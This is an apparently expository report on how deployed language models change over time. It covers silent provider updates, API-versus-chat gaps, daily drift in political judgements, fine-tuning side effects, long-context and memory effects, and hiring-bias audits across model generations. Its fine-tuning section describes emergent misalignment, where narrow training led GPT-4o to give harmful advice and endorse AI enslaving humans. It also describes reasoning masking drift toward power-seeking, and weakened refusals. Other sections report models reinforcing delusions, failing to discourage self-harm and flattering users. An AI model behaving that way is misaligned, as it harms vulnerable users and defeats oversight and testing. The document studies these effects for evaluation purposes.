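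Users would also find a 3% drop hard to confirm. If it means that the pass rate fell from 70% to 67%, someone comparing two separate samples of tasks would need about 3,800 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A programmer who tries a few dozen tasks is very unlikely to be able to distinguish such a decline from chance.

Both companies had aimed at one improvement and affected something else. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a check for such side effects. Before an update, the developer commits to a description of the inputs on which behaviour should change. It then compares the old and new models on real traffic to measure how much behaviour has changed on other inputs. The check doesn't require correct answers, because it only measures whether behaviour differs. It would suit a narrow update, such as a corrected fact. It would have been less useful for GPT-4o or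 the length limit, because both changes were meant to apply to almost every kind of conversation.

### Complaints without a single cause

Users' complaints cannot always be traced to a change this large. In September 2025, programmers began to report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the company's investigation. OpenAI moved all its employees to the set-up its customers used, removed more than 60 internal switches that turned features on and off, and assigned a team to spend a week full-time proposing and testing explanations.

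The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises a conversation when it grows too long, then continues from the summary. Accuracy fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions included one. Testing showed no problems with the web search feature or with two months of changes to the prompt.

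Part of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the product, as more sessions ran long enough to be summarized and people connected more external tools to the agent. OpenAI had advantages that outside researchers lack: complete logs, the ability to change one component at a time, and examples sent in by users. It still found only small contributing causes.

### The chat product and the API

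Outside researchers usually test models through the API, because a program can send thousands of requests, but most people use the same models in a chat product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, in 56 conversations. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, on subjects such as conspiracies, signs of mania and home-made scientific theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. For the chat product, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

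Two assistants graded every reply for negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or giving harmful advice, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting professional help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 and could record several in one reply. The averages per reply were as follows.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
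| Negative behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o reinforced delusions more through the API than in the chat product. It hardly ever suggested outside help through the API, but did so about 40 times as much in the chat product. A researcher who had tested only the API would have greatly overstated the danger to ordinary users. GPT-5 did better through the API than in the chat product, but with 14 conversations in each condition, the published margins of error are wide enough that its differences could be due to chance.

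OpenAI's documentation said the API names in the test pointed to the models used in ChatGPT, so a tester had reason to expect matching results. The results may have differed because ChatGPT had a different system prompt or different filters, or sent sensitive conversations to another model. A provider can also make the two differ deliberately. MacRumors reported on November 23, 2026, that OpenAI was releasing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ChatGPT's Chat tab, adjusted for everyday conversation.

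Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with those SpiralBench had published in mid-August for the same 14 opening messages. In August, the alias gpt-5-chat-latest had produced about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results had barely changed. A difference in procedure would probably have affected both models, so it is less likely to explain the reversal.

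Some doubt remains because the October requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter after scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those they got directly. If the model did change, it improved, and OpenAI broke no promise, because the alias was supposed to follow whatever model ChatGPT was using. But a warning based on the August test would then have been badly out of date by October.

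### Thirty days of political judgements

Episodes like these are weak evidence of how often models change, because people tend to investigate when something has visibly gone wrong. Measurements planned in advance give a fairer picture. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots the same questions twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots were Mistral's, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. Each scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

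When Gemini and the Claude models scored the same presidential action 25 days apart, each model's two scores differed by 0.46–0.62 points on average. Scores from different models on the same day typically differed more, by 0.67–0.88 points, although the two Opus settings differed by only 0.38.

Drift accounted for only a small part of the 25-day difference. When Vasilyev asked one of these models twice in succession, its scores already differed by 0.27–0.39 points. The order of the questions changed every day, which probably explains a further 0.08–0.20. The difference grew by only 0.06–0.14 as the gap increased from one day to 25. Without same-day repeats, a comparison of answers from the beginning and end of the month would have overestimated the drift several times over.

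Growth was slow on average, but some changes were sudden. On September 27, Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The chatbot's comments became about three times as long, its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its scores for presidential actions moved closer to zero. The user saw no sign that a different system might be answering, apart from a few renamed or missing options. Mistral's scores 25 days apart differed by about 1.0 point, more than the usual difference between models.

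Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days between September 15 and 21. The share of actions it scored as exactly zero rose from 0.3% to 8% at the lower effort setting and from 2.5% to 14% at the higher one. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The cause is unknown, and Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month.

The change in Claude Sonnet 5 was smaller. On six days, it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as having smaller effects, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A user could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

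Vasilyev found these changes by searching past data, and searching enough measures will turn up some unusual periods by chance. The Mistral change is still beyond reasonable doubt, because on five of eight measures, every daily value after the switch fell outside the range of values before it. To avoid picking out unusual days for Opus, Vasilyev compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

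Three of the four models thus appear to have changed within a month, although none of the changes reversed the overall pattern of judgements. Vasilyev also cites a 2025 study in which Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some of which matched no known update. Such variation under one model name is consistent with OpenAI's measurements of its own traffic, in which rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week within a deployment.

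### Why outsiders struggle to identify an update

An outsider can see only a model's answers. If they change, the provider may have altered the model or the system around it, or sent the question to a different model. A chatbot that searches the web may also have found new pages. The change may also be due to chance, because models can answer differently even with their randomness setting at zero. A null test can help rule out chance, but few researchers have reported what size of change their tests could detect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), none of the outside studies of drift it reviews reports this, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues.

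A change that is clearly larger than chance would produce can still have several explanations. Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a passage of ethnonationalist pseudo-science from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, its scores were all between 70 and 75, while the API's average stayed at about 25. The researchers conclude that xAI had silently changed the web product's configuration, and note that Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on November 7.

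The website might instead have produced the same result by starting to send questions to a different model, Grok 4 Fast, which gave a score of exactly 70 in all 20 of its API tests later that month. In that case, neither model had changed. Users would have received the same high scores either way, but an auditor would need to know which explanation was right to reproduce or correct the fault.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers and measured how far the preferences that the other model learned from text tasks carried over to visual ones. In May 2026, the effect averaged 1.18 (Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong). In June, it was exactly zero in all eight repetitions. Liu had requested the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o both times and concluded that a silent update by OpenAI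 was the only plausible explanation.

But the requests had gone through a proxy, a third-party service between Liu and OpenAI. When Liu repeated the test on June 27 through another service, requesting the same snapshot, the effect returned at 0.99. OpenAI could have changed the model and then changed it back, but a fault in the proxy or the test software is a simpler explanation. It would also explain why every earlier June result was exactly zero, which is unusual for such a random process. A researcher should repeat a surprising result through a direct connection before blaming the provider.

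Better records would settle many of these cases. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine providers. All nine used version names or dates, but only five documented a snapshot that a customer could keep using, and two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases referred to. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using at a given time. One researcher scored the providers and the other checked the evidence, so a second full rating might change some individual scores.

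None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not connect those names to the dated snapshots that customers call. Six of the providers also had terms of service that banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use broadly enough to discourage benchmarking.

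At least part of the problem has a technical solution. Replicate, a company that hosts other organisations' models, labels each version with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file's contents and changes if they do. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the same version is still running. For a commercial chatbot, a hash of the weights alone would not be enough. That hash would have stayed the same throughout the Claude Code episode, so a complete record would also have to cover the system prompt, default settings, filters and routing.

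## Whether a released model stays the same: changes made by customers and users

Even a complete record of a provider's changes to a model would leave out the effects of what customers and users do with it. Customers can retrain the model on their own examples, and users can affect its answers without retraining it, by talking to it at length or giving it new kinds of problems.

### How training for one task affects others

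Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that a model uses for everything else. A company that trains a model to answer questions about its products may therefore also change the model's answers about medicine or politics. The company could easily miss this if it tests the model only on product questions.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples whose answers had security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the new model sometimes gave harmful advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20% of the new model's answers to eight selected questions and in none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

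The same flawed code did not make the model misbehave broadly when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad misbehaviour depends on the intent the answers seem to show. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that it works through a pattern of internal activity that is common to four unrelated subjects and exists in the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Blocking this pattern during training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

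The 20% figure probably overstates the danger to an ordinary customer. On a wider set of 48 questions, chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict harm in practice. Few companies would knowingly train a model on bad answers, but they might do it by accident, and inspecting the data may not prevent it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can pick up misbehaviour from another model's harmless-looking output, even after researchers filter out anything with bad associations.

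The discovery surprised specialists, so a reviewer a few years ago would probably not have tested for it. Researchers can now partly predict the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. But a single misbehaviour rate is a poor summary of the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compared eight open-weight models and thirteen training sets, warns that two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

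### A change that reasoning hid

A customer that tests for side effects can still miss a large one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026, Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which always answers directly. The other, Qwen3.5-9B, has a mode for written reasoning that the user can switch on or off. He trained every version of a model on the same questions but varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

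Kaplan then gave the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would turn down resources or influence they did not need for their task. Other tests covered human oversight and harmful requests. The table shows how the percentage of acceptable answers to the 30 questions changed, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

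| Share of examples that were harmful | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful examples rose, although the drop at 25% was too small to distinguish from chance. The medical answers followed the same pattern. When 75% of the examples were harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

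Letting the model reason for just 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) hid most of the change, shrinking the drop at 75% from 21 points to 5. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning something harmful and then covering it up, since less than 2% of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more chance to take effect, and the experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

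A test is therefore evidence only about the configuration tested. Companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, and a model that passed with reasoning on could fail after such a change, even with the same weights. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. An overall average can also hide the problem. In a preliminary run with only harmful examples, the average score across seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

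Looking inside the model is a more sensitive check, but the results are harder to interpret. When 75% of the training examples were harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful version. But training on correct advice had already moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful examples then did, and it had not made the model's answers about resources and influence worse. The measure can show that a model has changed, but a tester needs a comparison with harmless training to know whether the change is bad.

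The study has several limits. Both models are small, Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, and most versions came from a single training run. The questions were all in chat format and looked like tests. In the main experiments, Kaplan repeated the question whenever Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, which probably hid some of the drift. The 90% threshold may therefore be different for larger models or other data, and few real customers have training data that is three-quarters harmful.

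The results for correct advice may matter more to those customers. After training only on correct medical answers, the share of harmful requests that Llama refused fell by 19 percentage points, and the share that Qwen refused with reasoning off fell by 31 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, but earlier research had also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. A hospital could train a model on good data, see its medical answers improve, and not realise that the model had become easier to misuse.

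### Long conversations and stored memory

A model's answers can also change while its weights and settings stay the same, because the model reads the earlier conversation each time it replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real chat histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots. As in deployment simulation, each model wrote the next reply in a conversation, and another model judged it. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time when the history was 350 messages longer.

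An extra 100 messages of conversation history raised the rate of replies that encouraged delusions by about four percentage points and of those that encouraged a personal bond by about six, but had no clear effect on flattery or on helping users to cause harm. Moore and colleagues chose harmful conversations on purpose, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Newer models often did better, though progress was uneven across models and behaviours. GPT-5.4 encouraged delusions in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o.

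Disagreement from the user can have a similar effect in much shorter conversations. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Performance on ordinary tasks can also fall. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites an experiment in which it dropped by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived over several messages.

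But harmful answers earlier in a conversation don't always make a model's later answers worse. Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question to the original Qwen, written as if the model had given the answers itself. With reasoning on, its answers were no worse than when the exchanges were correct. On 55 of 790 questions, though, it reasoned for so long that it never answered.

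Memory carries this influence from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (2026) describes models that answered objective questions by repeating a user's false or extreme beliefs, because those beliefs were in the stored notes about the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made answers more deferential for every kind of user it tested. The prompt with memory also told the model to make its replies personal and engaging, which may account for part of the difference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles increased agreement with the user in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout.

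Two people who use the same version of a chatbot can be treated differently because of what each told it months ago. Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that users may not notice, because a system that relies more on their history can also feel more helpful. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument is a reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings alone.

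Reviewers can test for these effects before release by using long conversation histories and accounts with saved memories. The main obstacle is getting realistic data. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer conversations. A provider has far more data but must also protect its users' privacy.

### New uses and new users

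The mix of uses can change a great deal in one year. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, automatically classified about a million messages. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, mostly because existing users changed what they did. Total messages also rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day, so messages unrelated to work increased about eightfold. A fault that affected a constant share of those messages would have occurred about eight times as often in June 2025 as a year earlier.

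Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. *Brainrot* (2026) cites surveys, based mainly on Reddit posts, in which personal support made up 31% of uses. Chatterji and colleagues consider such posts unrepresentative, and people probably do write more about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. Still, 1.9% of the message volume in June 2025 would be about 50 million messages a day. Anthropic measured a broader category, questions about what to do in one's own life, including health, careers and money, and found it in about 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026.

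Topic labels may also miss personal conversations that are partly about something else. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They compared each regular user's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. One of the two researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that people almost always asked for something as well, such as an explanation of what a new medicine does. The participants did paid online tasks and were mostly young, so they don't represent their countries.

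Carrigan, in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations with it*, quotes an Anthropic finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10% fewer personal conversations. A reviewer would therefore be unwise to assume that a trend towards personal use among experienced users of one product will appear in another.

The users have changed as well. Among active ChatGPT users whose names indicated a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names soon after launch, compared with 48% by June 2025. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

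Such shifts alone can change a system's average performance. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of English conversations and 5% of those in other languages. If the share of conversations in other languages rises from 30% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 3.5%, although nobody gets worse service. A review would remain accurate after this shift if it reported the error rate for each language instead of only the average.

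A reviewer could have listed most of these uses before release. People had confided in simpler chatbots for decades, and translation and health questions were obvious uses of a system that answers questions. Companies often failed to foresee how common a use would become, as OpenAI admitted about deeply personal advice. A use can also be common in a particular country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in the Pakistani conversations, at 7.2%, but OpenAI's global categories do not show it separately. Growth is easier to anticipate when the provider causes it. Multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image feature in April 2026.

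Combinations of uses are harder to list. One Brazilian user in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's collection asked for an explanation of a Bible verse, then described a religious role and a health condition that made the role hard to fulfil. Separate tests of religious and medical questions might both miss such a conversation. A test that replays recent conversations would include some like it, but would not show how common they will become after release.

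### Models that anyone can download

The provider of a commercial chatbot can monitor its traffic and correct or withdraw the model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control. Anyone can keep a copy, retrain it and run it privately, as Kaplan did with Qwen and Llama on a rented server. Even if the developer later finds a fault and publishes a better version, it cannot recall the old copies or find out who still uses them.

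Downloadable models have advantages for testing. A copy's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a customer need not worry about silent updates from the developer. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity and sometimes correct it, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring bias.

Review before release matters more for these models because the developer has few chances to act afterwards. Before release, the developer could fine-tune the model on the kinds of data customers are likely to use, then test the results with reasoning on and off. These tests would show how easily ordinary training weakens the safeguards, though they would not cover every alteration. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also inspect its customers' data after release. Betley and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a fine-tuned model can cause kinds of harm that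 do not appear in its training data.

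## Whether bias findings carry over: hiring across model generations

When an employer switches to a newer model, its old bias tests are useful only if the new model treats applicants much as the old one did. Hiring is a good place to check this because researchers have run similar paired tests on models from several years and can compare the results with large experiments on human employers.

### Fourteen models and one question

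Gao and colleagues gave the same test to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers showed the model one candidate at a time, along with the employer, job title, location and date of the advertisement, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

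GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. A similar test compared men's and women's names in thirteen of the models, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women and two showed no significant gap. The table shows seven of the models, and a positive gap means the model favoured White names or men.

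| Model | Released | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
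| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Most of these gaps are well within the four-fifths threshold. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

### Why only split pairs count

Suppose that a model accepts both candidates in a certain number of pairs. Those pairs add equally to the acceptance rates of Black and White names, so they cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. Pairs in which the model rejects both candidates add nothing to either rate. The gap therefore depends only on the split pairs, in which the two names got different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is

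(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%.

If the name had no systematic effect, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be as likely to favour one name as the other, like a coin toss. About 698 would favour the White name, give or take 19 or so. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one. With b pairs favouring the White name and c favouring the Black name, the statistic is

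(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the same formula gives 0.6. Pairs that share an advertisement aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with each advertisement as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

A name can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7% of the total, but these favoured Black and White names about equally. The names may have changed decisions in both directions, or the model may have given inconsistent answers to identical requests. Gao and colleagues set the model's randomness setting to zero and treated its answers as fixed. A null test, which repeats identical requests, would show how many of the differences were due to noise.

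### The human baseline

Gao and colleagues modelled their test on an experiment with human employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names.

The main result of the human experiment is a gap of 2.1 points, practically the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's. Gao and colleagues put the human gap at 1.6 points and conclude that the model's was larger. Their figure may come from a regression, where it measures the gap for only one reference group, such as men under 40 who listed no clubs.

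Equal gaps in percentage points can have different consequences. The human employers contacted White applicants about 9% more often than Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all candidates, so its gap meant that it accepted candidates with White names only about 2% more often than those with Black names, but it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often.

Human employers also differed in how much they discriminated. Kline and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women fared equally on average only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. If all 108 companies adopted one model with the same instructions, the average gap could shrink even as some companies that had treated applicants equally became biased.

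### Opposite results from the same model

Other audits suggest that GPT-3.5 does not simply favour White men. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had the model score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names, work histories, education and skills at random, so average scores should have been nearly equal across large groups if names made no difference. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

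A test of race alone would have missed most of this, because the model's advantage for Black women and its penalty for Black men nearly cancel out. Black candidates average (0.38 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.04 and White candidates average (0.22 + 0) / 2 = 0.11, a gap of only 0.07 points. Gao and colleagues do not break down their racial gaps by sex, so a similar pattern could underlie the small gaps they found. Human employers showed a different pattern in Kline and colleagues' experiment, where the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men.

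If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of An and colleagues' candidates would get the job. Compared with similar White men, the chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. The researchers later tested four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

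*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports similar results for hiring but not for pay. The tests, from a 2024 thesis, used 120 real résumés and seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. But five of the seven models offered women less pay on average, and the overall gap was under three cents on the dollar.

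Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They tested five models on 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that signalled different combinations of sex and ethnic group. Every model estimated salaries 1–3% higher for the male versions, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test.

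GPT-3.5 appears in all four audits, with different results for men and women.

| Audit | Question to GPT-3.5 | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview, yes or no? | Men |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hire, yes or no? | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | How much pay to offer? | Men |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Men |

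The pay results are the easiest to reconcile with the rest, because a model could favor a woman in hiring and still offer her less pay. It can answer a salary question by predicting what such a person earns, and Gerszberg and colleagues note that women working full-time in the US earn about 84 cents for every dollar paid to men.

The opposite results on hiring are harder to explain. The researchers may have used different snapshots of GPT-3.5, and they used different cutoffs for success. Because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of Gao and colleagues' candidates, a name could change the outcome only for candidates it was close to rejecting. With the cutoff of 80 in An and colleagues' study, a name could change the outcome for candidates near the top third. A model might favour women among strong applicants and men among weak ones, though neither study tested this directly.

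The content of the résumé matters too. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as names, with men more often called "decisive" and women more often "empathetic". The researchers separated these effects on 300 résumés. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Switching to the male version's descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. Part of what looks like a response to a person's sex may therefore be a response to words that people more often use about men.

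Results on race also conflict. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for instance in negotiations over a car. Black women's names led to the worst outcomes, although GPT-3.5 had given Black women the highest scores in An and colleagues' test. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes systems that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They preferred White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages give the share of tests and don't measure the size of each preference, so they can't be compared with a gap in acceptance rates.

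Vohra and Ravikiran found an average racial gap of only 0.2 points in newer models' yes-or-no decisions, small enough to be due to chance. The average covers five models, so it could hide a larger gap in one of them. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias in their Indian and US tests, but Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in favour of Black candidates once they added realistic details about the employer.

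The job advertisement may explain some of these differences. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, inclusive wording led some models to favour candidates who weren't White, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. Gao and colleagues' prompts gave the employer and job title but not the text of the advertisement, so their results do not show how such wording would have changed the models' decisions.

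### Whether later training reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later stages of training that shape a base model's answers, caused the reversal. In their explanation, early models learned a preference for White names from their training text, later training overcorrected it, and the newest methods are bringing models closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, going from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

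The evidence for this explanation is weak. The only 2023 model is GPT-3.5-turbo, and its result could be particular to that model. Gerszberg and colleagues tested several other models from that period and found that they generally favoured women for hiring. The later models don't clearly move towards neutrality either, since three of the four released in 2026 still significantly favoured Black names. The two Llama models in the table had very different racial gaps despite being released four months apart, which may have more to do with their size than their release date.

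Gao and colleagues also argue that racial and gender gaps rise and fall together, which would suggest a common cause. In their published figures, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31 across the thirteen models, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the later models do not support this argument. A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

Some details of the experiment also limit what it can show. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the racial test and 45% in the gender test under the same instructions. The paper does not explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap between groups. Gao and colleagues also turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models in a small follow-up, a slight ratings advantage for Black names shrank further.

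Whatever the cause, an employer could not safely have relied on an old result. An employer using GPT-3.5-turbo might have raised Black applicants' acceptance rate by two points to offset the bias. If it had then switched to Llama 3.1 8B and kept the adjustment, the gap in favour of Black applicants would have been about five points instead of three. Reviewers in 2023 knew that names could affect decisions, which remained true, but they could not have inferred from the 2023 results which group the next model would favour.

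### Evidence from real employers

None of these audits observed an employer using a model. Field studies can show whether AI makes a real process more or less equal, but many examine systems other than general-purpose language models.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a matching model trained for this purpose suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them. The researchers compared women's chance of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

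If Jobindex had simply contacted the model's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the model's suggestions and 0.85 when they checked them first. Recruiters who used the model thus contacted a more balanced group than the model's top candidates or the people recruiters contacted without it. But recruiters chose when to use the model, often based on the industry and difficulty of the job, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed. The model's suggestions were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters checked them.

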